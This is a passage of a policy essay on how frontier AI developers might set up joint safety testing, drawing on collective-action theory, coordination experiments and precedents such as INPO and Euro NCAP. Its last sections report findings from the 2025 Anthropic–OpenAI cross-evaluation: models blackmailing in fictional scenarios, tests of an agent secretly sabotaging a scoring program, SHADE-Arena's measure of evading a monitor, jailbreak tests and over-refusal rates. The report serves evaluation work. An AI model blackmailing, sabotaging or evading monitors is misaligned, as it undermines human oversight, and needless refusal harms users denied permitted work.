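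Young replied that slow arms-control talks and failed environmental negotiations showed how difficult bargaining between states can be. Moravcsik (1999), in *Theory and Method in the Study of International Negotiation*, answered that such delays more often come from domestic politics. Nuclear arms talks between East and West moved slowly for years, then concluded almost at once after Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet aims, which a better mediator could not have done.

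This evidence counts more against the need for an outside leader than against the need for any leader. Mitterrand did much of what an entrepreneurial leader does, but from inside the group. Moravcsik argues that such people are plentiful when the parties have enough at stake, so an agreement seldom depends on any one of them.

Elinor Ostrom documented groups that govern themselves without a dominant leader or outside authority. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes an inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where fishers had clashed over the best sites. After years of trial and error, they listed the sites, drew lots for starting positions and moved to the next site each day, so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers largely enforced the system themselves, because anyone whose turn it was at a good site had a reason to watch for intruders.

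Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear membership, rules users could help change, monitoring, and penalties that started small and rose with repeated violations. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, a 1992 laboratory study she published with James Walker and Roy Gardner, groups of eight shared a resource they could overuse. The groups did much better when members could talk to one another, and better still when they could also choose their own penalty system. Her work therefore supports self-organisation with enforcement, which demands more than a promise between rivals.

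### Which case fits three to six developers?

The group of frontier developers has three members if it includes only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and six if it also includes Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Both sizes are small by Olson's standards. He cites a study of a large bank in which the committees that took action had 6.5 members on average, compared with 14 for the others. A few developers can talk directly and notice who doesn't take part, which makes them a "privileged" or "intermediate" group in Olson's terms.

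Frontier AI developers may be close to a privileged group as far as money is concerned. Founding a testing body would probably cost a large developer little compared with its spending on computing, so one company might pay for it alone. But that company would still need the others to agree, because each developer has to provide access to its own models and accept a delay to its own releases.

Moravcsik's conditions only partly fit AI developers. The governments he studied formed a stable group that had bargained for decades, and because they were democracies, they could discover one another's aims fairly easily. AI developers are few and well staffed, and the executives who proposed cooperation in 2026 came from the companies themselves, as he would expect. But developers conceal their unreleased models' capabilities and release dates, and new competitors can enter the group within a few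 years.

That secrecy may give a neutral outside tester an advantage, because it could learn how several unreleased models perform, which the companies might not tell one another for commercial or legal reasons. Moravcsik points out, however, that parties who hide information from each other have similar reasons to hide it from a mediator, unless the mediator has some power over them. A tester that depends entirely on voluntary access may therefore lack the information it needs to be a useful broker.

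His finding about domestic politics also has a counterpart inside companies. A developer's safety team may want a joint test that its product managers see as a delay and its lawyers see as a risk. An outside leader could help by giving the safety team a specific proposal and an answer to the lawyers' objections. A broker who only carried messages between chief executives would not address this internal disagreement.

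Moravcsik studies how hard it is to reach a bargain and sets aside how hard it is to enforce one. European governments negotiated their treaties mostly by themselves but gave administrators and judges strong powers to apply those treaties from day to day. Developers might similarly design and agree on a testing scheme without an outside leader, yet still need an independent body to get tests run and deter refusals.

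In one of Ostrom's examples, fishers at Alanya could see when a boat was in the wrong place, but an AI developer cannot see whether a rival has skipped a test on its own computers. To organise themselves, developers would need a tester with enough access to do the checking that the fishers did for one another.

### What happens in the laboratory

In experiments, researchers can vary the group and the leader separately, which historical cases rarely allow. Many of these experiments use the minimum-effort game, in which the lowest effort by any member determines the result for everyone. Joint testing is somewhat similar, since one badly tested model can harm the whole industry's reputation.

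*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) describes an experiment in which people in groups of 14 to 16 each chose a number from 1 to 7 without talking. Each player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

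Nobody in this game profits by choosing a lower number than everyone else, so free riding does not explain why the large groups failed. Within a few rounds, the lowest choice in every large group had settled at 1, whereas most pairs who kept the same partner reached 7. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, attributes the pattern to strategic uncertainty, meaning players' doubts about what the others will do. A larger group is more likely to include a cautious player, and one is enough to keep the whole group's result low.

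In *The Illusion of Leadership*, Weber, Camerer and colleagues (2001) added a leader, a randomly chosen participant who urged the others after two or three rounds to choose the efficient number. Groups of two then succeeded, and groups of about ten failed. Players credited the leaders of small groups and blamed those of large ones, although the leaders differed only by chance. Weber and colleagues conclude that people attribute the effect of group size to the quality of the leader. Historians of joint safety schemes could make the same mistake, because an energetic founder is easier to notice than a favourable number of members.

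A leader who could do more than give one speech did better. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), Jordi Brandts and David Cooper put players in groups of four, close to the number of leading AI developers. Each player chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours and earned 200 points, minus 5 for each hour worked, plus a bonus for each hour worked by the least active member. With a bonus of 6 points per hour, everyone earned 240 if all worked 40 hours and 200 if nobody worked. A player who worked 40 hours while another did nothing earned zero. Most groups sank to low effort despite their small size.

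Brandts and Cooper then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14. Effort improved, but the large increases worked no better than the small one. Later cutting the bonus for groups that had reached high effort had little effect. For joint testing, this suggests that a modest subsidy at the start could be enough if the main obstacle is doubt about whether others will take part. It would not be enough if developers expected to profit by leaving.

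*It's What You Say, Not What You Pay*, a 2007 experiment, gave each group a manager who could change the bonus and send messages. Messages did more than money to raise effort in groups where it had fallen. The most effective messages asked for a specific high level of effort, explained that everybody would gain from it and implied that the pay was good. A developer or official who wants to start joint testing might likewise do better with a specific request, such as one named biology test on each company's next model, than with a general appeal for cooperation.

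### Going first and starting small

Leaders can also act before the others do. *Leadership and the Aggregation of International Collective Action* models a leader that first makes an intermediate contribution alone. The parties then match one another's further contributions, which in the model can produce cooperation without a binding agreement. A developer could do something similar by giving a common tester access to one model and offering wider access if its rivals follow.

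Laboratory results are less encouraging. In four-player minimum-effort games, some groups improved when one member moved first in public, but most remained inefficient despite the leader's efforts.

How much leading by example can achieve depends on how developers' contributions combine. If one developer writes a good virology test and shares it, the others benefit even if they write none. If several developers pay into a common fund, one can give more to make up for another giving less. But a developer cannot make up for a rival's untested model by testing its own twice. Leading by example is therefore likely to work better for creating tests than for getting every frontier model tested.

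*AI coordination needs clear wins*, an essay on cooperation between AI labs, recommends starting with small tasks that are likely to succeed. It argues that influence grows when people see someone use it successfully, and shrinks after a failure. Its evidence comes from US presidents' dealings with Congress, which differ a good deal from dealings between competing companies.

Experiments offer some support for the advice. Cooper, Hamman and Weber found that leaders protected their credibility by sometimes not recommending an investment that might have paid off, which made players more likely to follow their later recommendations. James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson (2006) studied a two-round game in which each player could cooperate or exploit the other. Joint earnings were highest when about a third of the total stakes came in the first round, which let players learn whether to trust their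 partner before the larger second round.

Growing a group gradually can also help. In experiments, some groups that began with two players and slowly added newcomers who knew the group's history stayed efficient at sizes where groups normally fail. A testing scheme might likewise start with two or three developers and let others join after several successful tests. The founders would have to avoid changing the terms for each newcomer, since the other members' confidence depends on the group's record.

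### How far students resemble firms

Most of the players in these experiments were students who could lose only a few dollars. A frontier developer has more reason to be cautious because it could lose sales, secrets or its lead over competitors. But it also has more time, lawyers who can write a contract, and executives who have known their counterparts for years. Because of these advantages, the games in which players could not talk are a poor guide to what developers could agree on once they start talking.

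A leader's experience seems to matter somewhat. In a 2006 experiment, Cooper had either students or experienced managers lead groups of students, and the managers brought failing groups to high effort faster. But a manager who can persuade subordinates in a laboratory may have less success with a rival chief executive.

The larger difference is in the payoffs. A player in the minimum-effort game who expects the others to choose 7 does best by choosing 7 too, but a developer that expects its rivals to spend four weeks on testing might do best by releasing its model during those weeks. Messages can remove doubt about what others will do without removing the profit from moving first. The experiments are therefore better evidence about starting a scheme that its members already want than about keeping members in it during a race.

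Competition between groups can instead help their members coordinate. When experimenters paid only the group with the higher minimum choice, its members coordinated better than groups playing without a competitor. If business customers or governments bought mainly from developers inside a testing scheme, competition with outsiders might similarly strengthen the scheme. That would require buyers to care about the tests, whereas the experiment guaranteed the winning group a reward.

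### Models of AI developers in a race

Game-theoretic models of AI development include a temptation that the minimum-effort game leaves out, which is to neglect safety in order to get ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. Safety work slows a team down, the team that is furthest ahead wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. Adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can raise the danger.

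They also find that the danger rises when teams know more about one another's capabilities. A team that learns it is slightly behind may drop its precautions to catch up. Joint testing could have this effect if developers saw how close a rival's unreleased model was to their own. The result depends on a winner-takes-all race with a simple trade-off between speed and safety, but it gives a reason, besides antitrust law, for a shared tester to keep each developer's scores from the others before release.

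Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield are more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treat responsible development as a collective action problem and ask what would make cooperation a sensible choice for each company. A developer is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the others to do so, if it would lose little by cooperating when they don't, and if it would gain little by defecting when they do. It also helps if mutual cooperation brings large benefits and mutual defection brings large losses.

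Different leaders can affect different parts of a developer's decision to take part. A broker can build trust by collecting promises and reporting whether companies keep them. A tester with good security makes taking part less risky for a developer. Neither can do much about the sales a developer gains by skipping a test, but a law or a large customer can take that gain away.

Repeated dealings might also keep companies from skipping tests. Suppose that skipping one test gains a developer *g*, but ends cooperation that would have been worth *b* to it at every later release. Let *d* be the weight it gives each release compared with the one before. The developer does better by cooperating if *g* is less than *bd*/(1 − *d*). If *g* is 4 and *b* is 1, then *d* must be above 0.8. A developer that expects the next model to decide the race will give later releases much less weight, so voluntary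 cooperation would be weakest when developers believed the stakes were highest. At *d* = 0.5, for example, future cooperation is worth only 1, and the developer skips the test.

Penalties can make up for a short horizon. In *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), The Anh Han and colleagues compare punishing all risky development with punishing only developers who voluntarily sign a binding safety commitment and then break it. Punishing all risky development can be harmful because it also stops risks that would have benefited society. Punishing only broken commitments produced good results across the short races they modelled.

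The penalty in their model can come from the other developers or from an institution. If real developers jointly punished a rival for releasing an AI model, they would face the same antitrust problems as an agreed pause. They would also have to prove that the rival had broken its commitment, and the rival might refuse them the access they needed to do so. An institution with its own access and legal authority could handle both problems, but someone would first have to persuade the developers to sign.

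## How other industries started joint schemes

Other industries have tried several versions of what AI developers are now considering. Four schemes cover much of the range:

- US electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to inspect one another's nuclear plants.
- Fourteen US chipmakers founded SEMATECH in 1987 to develop better manufacturing methods, and the federal government paid about half the cost.
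- Governments, motoring organisations and consumer groups started Euro NCAP, which published its first crash-test ratings of European cars in 1997.
- Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental commitments, in 1985, and US companies adopted it at the end of the decade.

SEMATECH was about research rather than safety, but its members also had to decide what to show their competitors.

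### What prompted each scheme and who proposed it

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The backlash hit every US utility with a nuclear plant, including those that had run their plants well. In *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of the industry's response, Rees writes that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

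William Lee, the utility executive who chaired INPO's board, dated the idea for INPO to April and May 1979. He told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that he and his colleagues had confused safety with compliance, according to the transcript in its *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). In October, a presidential commission on the accident recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards", and the industry founded INPO in December. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) traces INPO to that recommendation. If Lee's dates are right, the utilities already had the idea by then, and the recommendation made it harder for them to drop it.

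The chemical industry also acted after a disaster. In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and Canada's chemical association launched Responsible Care the following year. *Voluntary Codes* (Webb) quotes the association's president, Jean Bélanger, who feared that after one company's mistake "we will all be tarred by the same brush". *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) dates the US programme to 1989 and describes it as a response to the industry's poor public image.

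Chipmakers faced a commercial threat. The United States had lost its lead in chip manufacturing by 1985, when a new factory cost about $1 billion, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The Pentagon did not want to depend on foreign chips. Charles Sporck, who ran National Semiconductor, campaigned among other chief executives for a joint effort. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department help pay for it, as Arena noted at the time.

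Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel, took charge of SEMATECH in 1988, after the companies had already agreed to form it, so he deserves more credit for making the consortium work than for starting it. Larry Browning, Janice Beyer and Judy Shetler reconstructed its early years from interviews, observation and documents in *Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry* (1995). They found that cooperation grew out of a disorderly start, as people and companies contributed to the industry without asking for an immediate return. Noyce set an example by taking a job that SEMATECH had struggled to fill.

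Before Euro NCAP, the law required carmakers to pass basic crash tests, but nobody published the results, so buyers could not compare cars. No single disaster led to the programme. Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* names the British and Swedish governments, the motoring federation FIA and an international consumer testing group as its first backers. According to The AA's *20 years of Euro NCAP*, written by one of the programme's founding members, carmakers attacked the tests and claimed that cars would have to be built like battering rams to pass.

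Moravcsik found that outsiders seldom matter when the parties have enough at stake, and INPO, SEMATECH and Responsible Care fit that finding. In each, people inside the industry took the lead because they expected to lose from doing nothing. Carmakers had no such reason to publicise their own weaknesses and probably would not have done so without an outside leader.

### Who paid first

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had a budget of $11 million for 1980, its first full year. Each utility paid one share for joining, one for each site and half a share for each reactor, at about $39,000 a share. A company with two reactors on one site owed roughly $117,000. By 11 March 1980, 54 of the 64 eligible utilities had paid, and none had refused. Utilities also lent INPO 11 of its first 36 staff, all experienced employees, so it could begin pilot inspections before it had hired enough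 inspectors of its own.

Utilities could expect to pass on some of the cost. President Carter had urged the state agencies that set electricity prices to let them recover safety spending promptly. An AI developer can try to raise its prices to cover the cost of testing, but its customers can switch to a rival.

SEMATECH needed far more money. According to the National Academies, it began with a budget of about $200 million, and its members represented about 75% of the US chip industry. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, put the federal subsidy at $100 million a year.

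Congress had also reduced the legal risk before SEMATECH began by passing the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, the forerunner of the 1993 law that might protect joint AI tests. Ham, Linden and Appleyard count more than 575 research consortia registered by the end of 1995 in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan*. The count shows that many companies wanted the protection, but it doesn't show how many would have worked together without it.

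Euro NCAP's founders did not have to persuade carmakers to pay for its launch. FIA Region I's *Euro NCAP marks 20th anniversary of life saving crash tests* (2017) puts spending over two decades at more than €160 million, averaging about €8 million a year. Responsible Care needed less new money to start because the trade associations already had staff, members and budgets. But those associations depended on the companies they were supposed to hold to account.

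INPO's first budget would be worth a little over $40 million today, a small sum for the largest AI developers. They might find it harder to copy the utilities' practice of lending staff, because a utility could lend an engineer without helping a competitor take its customers.

### What brought in the holdouts

INPO had no legal power over utilities, and its founders hoped that insurance would give it some influence over them. A new industry-owned insurer, now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), planned to cover the cost of the replacement electricity a utility has to buy after a serious reactor accident. Starting six months after an accident, it would pay $2 million a week for a year and $1 million a week for another year. The estimated premium was $1.7 million a year for each reactor, so a utility with two reactors would pay nearly 30 times as much for the insurance as for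 INPO.

The regulators asked in March 1980 whether a utility could lose its insurance over a bad inspection. INPO's directors said they eventually wanted to link the two, but that lawyers had advised against requiring membership at the start. One director said they first had to resolve an antitrust issue.

By 2010, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) required the owners of nuclear plants to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) or arrange equivalent oversight. It also charged less to insure sites with top ratings. No utility had ever given up its INPO membership when the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO that year as a possible model for the oil industry.

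The new insurance gave utilities a reason to stay in INPO and act on its inspectors' findings, but it does not explain why they joined, because most had paid INPO before the insurance was available. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that utilities already had liability insurance before Three Mile Island. Since 1975, a federal law had also made them share the cost of a major accident. Neither arrangement led them to set up an effective body of their own before the accident.

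INPO also relied on peer pressure. As of 2010, its president met privately each year with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and revealed every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The head of a company with a site graded 4 had to explain the result on the spot. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had told the regulators in 1980 that he expected the inspection results to become public. Three decades later, INPO still showed a plant's results only to chief executives and site managers, although it alerted the regulator to serious problems. The secrecy may have encouraged candour, but it kept the public from seeing which plants had done badly.

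In its best-known confrontation, over the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO supplied expertise and pressure from other utilities, but only the regulator could close the plant. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom, where some employees slept on the job. INPO pressed the owner, Philadelphia Electric, with more inspections and letters, but was not satisfied with the company's response. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then ordered the plant to shut down. INPO's criticism of the company's recovery plan helped lead to the removal of several top executives in 1988.

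Euro NCAP relied on publicity. It could test a car without the maker's consent because anyone could buy one. In the first round, it tested seven small cars and rated them on a scale of up to four stars. The Rover 100 got one star. Its sales collapsed, and Rover withdrew it within six months, according to Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*. Five months after the first results, the Volvo S40 earned the four stars that manufacturers had called impossible. By 2017, nine out of ten new cars sold in Europe had a Euro NCAP rating.

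SEMATECH did not need every chipmaker to join, since its members could benefit from joint research without the others. T. J. Rodgers, head of the smaller chipmaker Cypress Semiconductor, objected to public money for a club of large companies. Three of the 14 founding members left in the early 1990s, but the consortium survived.

Responsible Care had less leverage over companies. The US association could expel a member that broke the code, but Nash notes that companies outside a trade association still get many of the benefits of its lobbying. A company therefore loses less from expulsion than it would from losing insurance. US law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA, the body that oversees them, but none of the four schemes made membership a legal condition of doing business.

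### What changed afterwards

US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by 2010, Claims Journal reports. They also had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. INPO may have contributed to these improvements, but every nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare with. Stricter federal regulation and the utilities' growing experience could also have contributed.

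Wolak and Taylor, who compared nuclear power with finance, partly credit INPO's monitoring and incentives for the nuclear industry's relative success in managing risk. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive gives the utilities most of the credit. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether an inspector paid by the industry can be impartial, and said INPO did not examine some plants rigorously enough.

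SEMATECH met its technical goals, but the National Academies consider its effect on the wider industry harder to judge. US chipmakers regained market share in the early 1990s, but a trade agreement with Japan and growth in the microprocessor business also helped them. Irwin and Klenow used company accounts to test whether SEMATECH made members spend more on research or let them avoid duplicating work. They found that members cut their own research spending by about $300 million. Sharing research saved the companies money, but this is a weak argument for a subsidy, because they would have had reason to share without one.

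Euro NCAP claims to have helped save more than 78,000 lives in its first 20 years. Stricter European crash-test laws, which took effect soon after the first ratings, probably account for some of those lives. The cases of the Rover 100 and the Volvo S40 are better evidence of the programme's own influence, because buyers and manufacturers reacted within months.

The strongest comparison of members with non-members comes from Responsible Care, where companies in the programme improved more slowly than those outside it. King and Lenox found this in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions that US plants must report to the federal government. A poor performer may join to improve its reputation, so membership alone is weak evidence that a company is safe. Later plant-level estimates were similar, and in several of them members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted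 air pollution by 7–9% relative to other plants.

King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions. The chemical industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Lenox told the newspaper that the industry as a whole was becoming cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. The public anger that produced Responsible Care may therefore have done more to reduce pollution than the programme itself.

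### Where AI differs

Joint testing of AI models would involve fewer companies than most of these schemes. But the testers would need to examine a more closely guarded product, and the methods for measuring it are less settled.

| Scheme | Companies | What others had to examine | How settled the measurements were |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | 64 eligible utilities in 1980 | Reactors that run for decades | Unsettled at first, so inspectors developed criteria on pilot visits |
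| SEMATECH | 14 chipmakers | Manufacturing methods and equipment | Well settled, since engineers can measure a chip's features and defects |
| Euro NCAP | Makers of the seven cars in the first round | Cars already on sale | Well settled, since testers can repeat the same crash |
| Responsible Care | 63 companies in Canada in 1994 | Safety and environmental practices | Mixed, since emissions are easier to measure than good management |
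| Joint AI testing | Three to six leading developers | Models not yet on sale | Unsettled, since developers use different thresholds |

AI developers should find it easier to reach an agreement than the utilities did, because there are fewer of them. But most US utilities in 1979 had a monopoly in their own area, so they could share best practices without losing customers to each other. The oil spill commission saw competition and trade secrets as obstacles to copying INPO for offshore drilling. It also warned against putting a safety body under the industry's lobbying association. Both concerns apply to AI developers, which sell similar products and have a strong interest in the rules.

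INPO inspectors, some of them on loan from other utilities, could walk around a reactor. Euro NCAP could buy the cars it tested. An AI tester can similarly use any model on public sale, but it needs the developer's permission to test one before release. Unless the developer has agreed to earlier tests, publicity about a bad result can therefore hurt it only after customers have the model.

SEMATECH's members were reluctant to reveal their manufacturing processes, so the consortium moved towards helping their equipment suppliers, as Peter Grindley, David Mowery and Brian Silverman describe in *SEMATECH and Collaborative Research* (1994). AI developers might likewise find it easier to pay jointly for better test questions and secure testing software than to open their unreleased models to one another.

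The speed of AI development is a further difficulty. An INPO inspection in 2010 took five to six weeks, including preparation and the report, and each site had one every two years. An AI developer may release several models in that time. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which draws on clinical trials and aviation, points out that AI capabilities change rapidly, so what needs testing before release keeps changing. It adds that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about the goal of a clinical trial or an aircraft's fitness to fly.

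An industry can start joint inspections before its methods for measuring safety are mature. INPO, the US nuclear power industry's safety body, called its first inspections pilots and used them to develop its criteria. However, its inspectors had years of operating experience and could borrow methods from the nuclear navy. AI testers have less past experience to learn from, and a test may become too easy for new models within a year or two.

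US reactor owners also need a federal licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a plant. A body that tests AI models voluntarily would have no comparable regulator behind it. The oil spill commission warned against relying on voluntary oversight alone, citing a US programme that from 2004 let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

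*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds considerable optimism among researchers who apply lessons from domestic nuclear safety regulation to AI. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares AI with civilian reactors rather than weapons, because critics object that the physical limits and central control of weapons have no equivalent in AI. This answers part of their objection, but reactors, unlike AI, also change slowly and have clear physical limits.

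*Beyond Training* (2026) rates industry self-regulation as the weakest of four ways to govern AI systems in use, partly because several technical checks mean little without a trusted outside verifier. The rating covers only self-regulation without independent certification, and the paper says accredited laboratories or independent auditors could improve self-regulation. A body like INPO, with its own inspectors and a separate regulator, would fall outside that category.

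Trout proposes using insurance to create an equivalent of INPO for AI developers. He says the Frontier Model Forum might be a beginning but has "a very long way to go". He favors a law that would require developers to insure against catastrophes and encourage them to form a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. The insurer would set safety conditions, and he argues that government backing could protect members from antitrust claims over safety practices. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but he says it did not fund the research.

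Trout's proposal would reach holdouts more directly than INPO did at first, because the law would require every developer to have insurance. But insurers would have to price disasters with no track record. Trout argues that a specialised insurer would at least pay attention to rare catastrophes that developers tend to neglect. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might help persuade developers that they share a reputation, but unlike Three Mile Island, it has not so far threatened the whole industry's ability to operate.

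Even INPO is having trouble recruiting new companies. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one start-up said it was too early to commit to rules developed for much larger plants. Meanwhile, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was planning to reduce its own inspections, partly because it trusted the industry's safety culture. The founder of a joint testing scheme for today's leading AI developers would face a similar problem whenever a new company caught up with them.

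## Developers testing each other's models

A developer can start a joint testing scheme by making the first offer to a competitor, though it cannot order rivals to join. It offers access to one of its models, relaxes the filters that would interfere with testing, lets the competitor publish the results and asks for the same in return. The developer risks little if the competitor refuses, because it can make access conditional on getting access back. If the competitor accepts, the two have a working example to show other developers.

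OpenAI and Anthropic carried out such an exchange in 2025. OpenAI called it the first major exercise in safety testing between AI labs.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) is Anthropic's account of the exchange, and OpenAI (2025) published its own on the same day, 27 August. Both companies describe it as a joint undertaking without saying who made the first offer. Anthropic thanks three people at OpenAI and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, for facilitating it, so an outsider may have helped arrange it.

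Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in early summer to run their in-house tests on each other's released models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's public API, and each relaxed some of the safety filters that run outside its own models. They showed each other their results before publication to reduce misunderstandings.

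OpenAI had slightly more access than Anthropic. It could read the reasoning that the Claude models wrote out before answering, and it quoted several passages. Anthropic could not run tests that depend on a model's private reasoning. It also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because Anthropic's tools did not work with the interface o3-pro required.

Anthropic mainly looked for harmful tendencies, such as helping with misuse, flattering users or undermining human oversight. It had a version of Claude play the user in about 1,000 simulated conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. Claude then scored the other models' behaviour, with their identities hidden in nearly all cases.

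OpenAI tested four things:

- whether a model keeps following its operator's instructions when a user tries to override them
- how well it resists jailbreaks
- how often it makes up facts
- whether it schemes, for example by secretly sabotaging a task or lying about what it has done

For the scheming tests, OpenAI used 13 simulated situations it had built with Apollo Research and ran each one 100 times. In one of them, an AI agent has to tidy up a scoring program and learns that its research funding depends on a low score. The test shows whether the agent slips in errors to lower it.

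### What they found

Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own best models on most of its tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic expected to help simulated users plan attacks or make drugs. o3 was sometimes too cautious, wrongly refusing requests in about 4% of a set of extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In a separate set of fictional scenarios, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%.

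OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best at putting an operator's instructions above a user's. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores on a test of keeping a password secret. In a test of factual questions without web search, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but made more mistakes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models performed almost the same on the scheming tests.

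These results are now out of date because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the reports came out and has released several newer models since. All six models tested were already on sale, so the exchange could not have informed the decision to release them.

Both companies also warned against using the results to rank their models. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, which is probably why GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming tests by looking for failures in its own smaller models. The test situations were deliberately extreme, so the rates do not show how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

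Anthropic said at the time that it expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of its safety testing. A year later, OpenAI named government agencies and safety organisations as its testers for Astra. Musk's call for wider cross-testing was only a proposal.

### Can a company judge its rival fairly?

A company that tests a competitor's product has reasons to be too harsh and reasons to be too lenient. A harsh report could win it customers, but a lenient one could get it leniency in return, and both companies would suffer if the public lost confidence in AI.

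The 2025 reports show little sign that the developers judged each other's models harshly. OpenAI's automatic grader gave the Claude models slightly lower scores than o3 and o4-mini on one jailbreak test. OpenAI's staff then read many of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors, which were more common for Claude. In one case, the grader counted a polite redirection as a failure because it was not a blunt refusal. OpenAI published this explanation even though it favoured a competitor.

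Readers cannot easily rule out that a company was lenient when testing another's model, because they cannot see which tests it chose not to run. Sharing results with the other company before publication can prevent mistakes, but it also gives the two companies a chance to soften their findings.

Publishing the methods limits bias for or against a rival. The rival or an independent researcher can repeat a test if a company exaggerates the rival's failures, and other specialists can point out if the company chose easy questions. Anthropic has worked to release several of its tests, including SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing.

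An outsider who repeats a published test may get different results, because the developers relaxed their filters only for each other. Readers also can't learn from the published methods which tests a company left out. Two developers could reduce that problem by publishing their list of tests before they start, as medical researchers do with the main measure of a clinical trial.

### Why two testers do not easily become six

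The developer that goes first can gain knowledge, reputation and influence. Anthropic learned about weaknesses in Claude from OpenAI's tests and improved its own tools by using them on unfamiliar models. Going first can also show customers and governments that a developer accepts scrutiny. If others adopt its tests, the developer gains some influence over what the industry measures.

A developer that lets a rival test its models also gives up control over how bad results are made public. Anthropic published examples of GPT-4.1 helping with dangerous requests, and OpenAI drew attention to Claude's many refusals. A company that takes part may look worse than one that doesn't, even if its models are safer.

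The 2025 tests posed little risk to trade secrets because both companies tested models that had already been released. A company that goes first could likewise start by sharing only released models, and offer access before release only after its rival had shared models in return.

Reciprocity weakens as the group grows. When two companies test each other's models, either can respond directly if the other tests poorly. In a group of six, one company could do little testing and rely on the other four to examine a rival's model. A newcomer with a small safety team might also have few tests to offer in return for access to a leading model.

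The work grows with the number of agreements. If six developers all tested one another, they would have to run 30 sets of tests, and each would need to learn how the other companies' models work and adapt its software to them. Anthropic described even its exchange with OpenAI as a substantial logistical investment that often required expertise in models it did not know well.

Both companies suggested other ways to expand the work. Anthropic thought that openly releasing test materials could reach more developers than direct coordination. OpenAI wanted more standardised testing software and saw a valuable role for independent evaluators such as CAISI and UK AISI.

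### The Frontier Model Forum as a standing convener

The Frontier Model Forum gives developers a permanent place to organise shared work. Its founders set it up in July 2023 to advance safety evaluations, support good practice and create trusted ways to share information about risks. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, the Forum's executive director listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). The list did not include SpaceXAI, whose head called for cross-testing three months later.

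Members of the Frontier Model Forum must show that they have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, according to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025). This keeps the group small and relevant, but it may also exclude new developers until they have caught up with the leaders.

The Forum's main agreement concerns information. The staff spent about a year working with the members' experts and lawyers on what competitors could share, as described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. All the members signed in March 2025, 20 months after the Forum's launch. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

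- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and other ways around a model's safeguards
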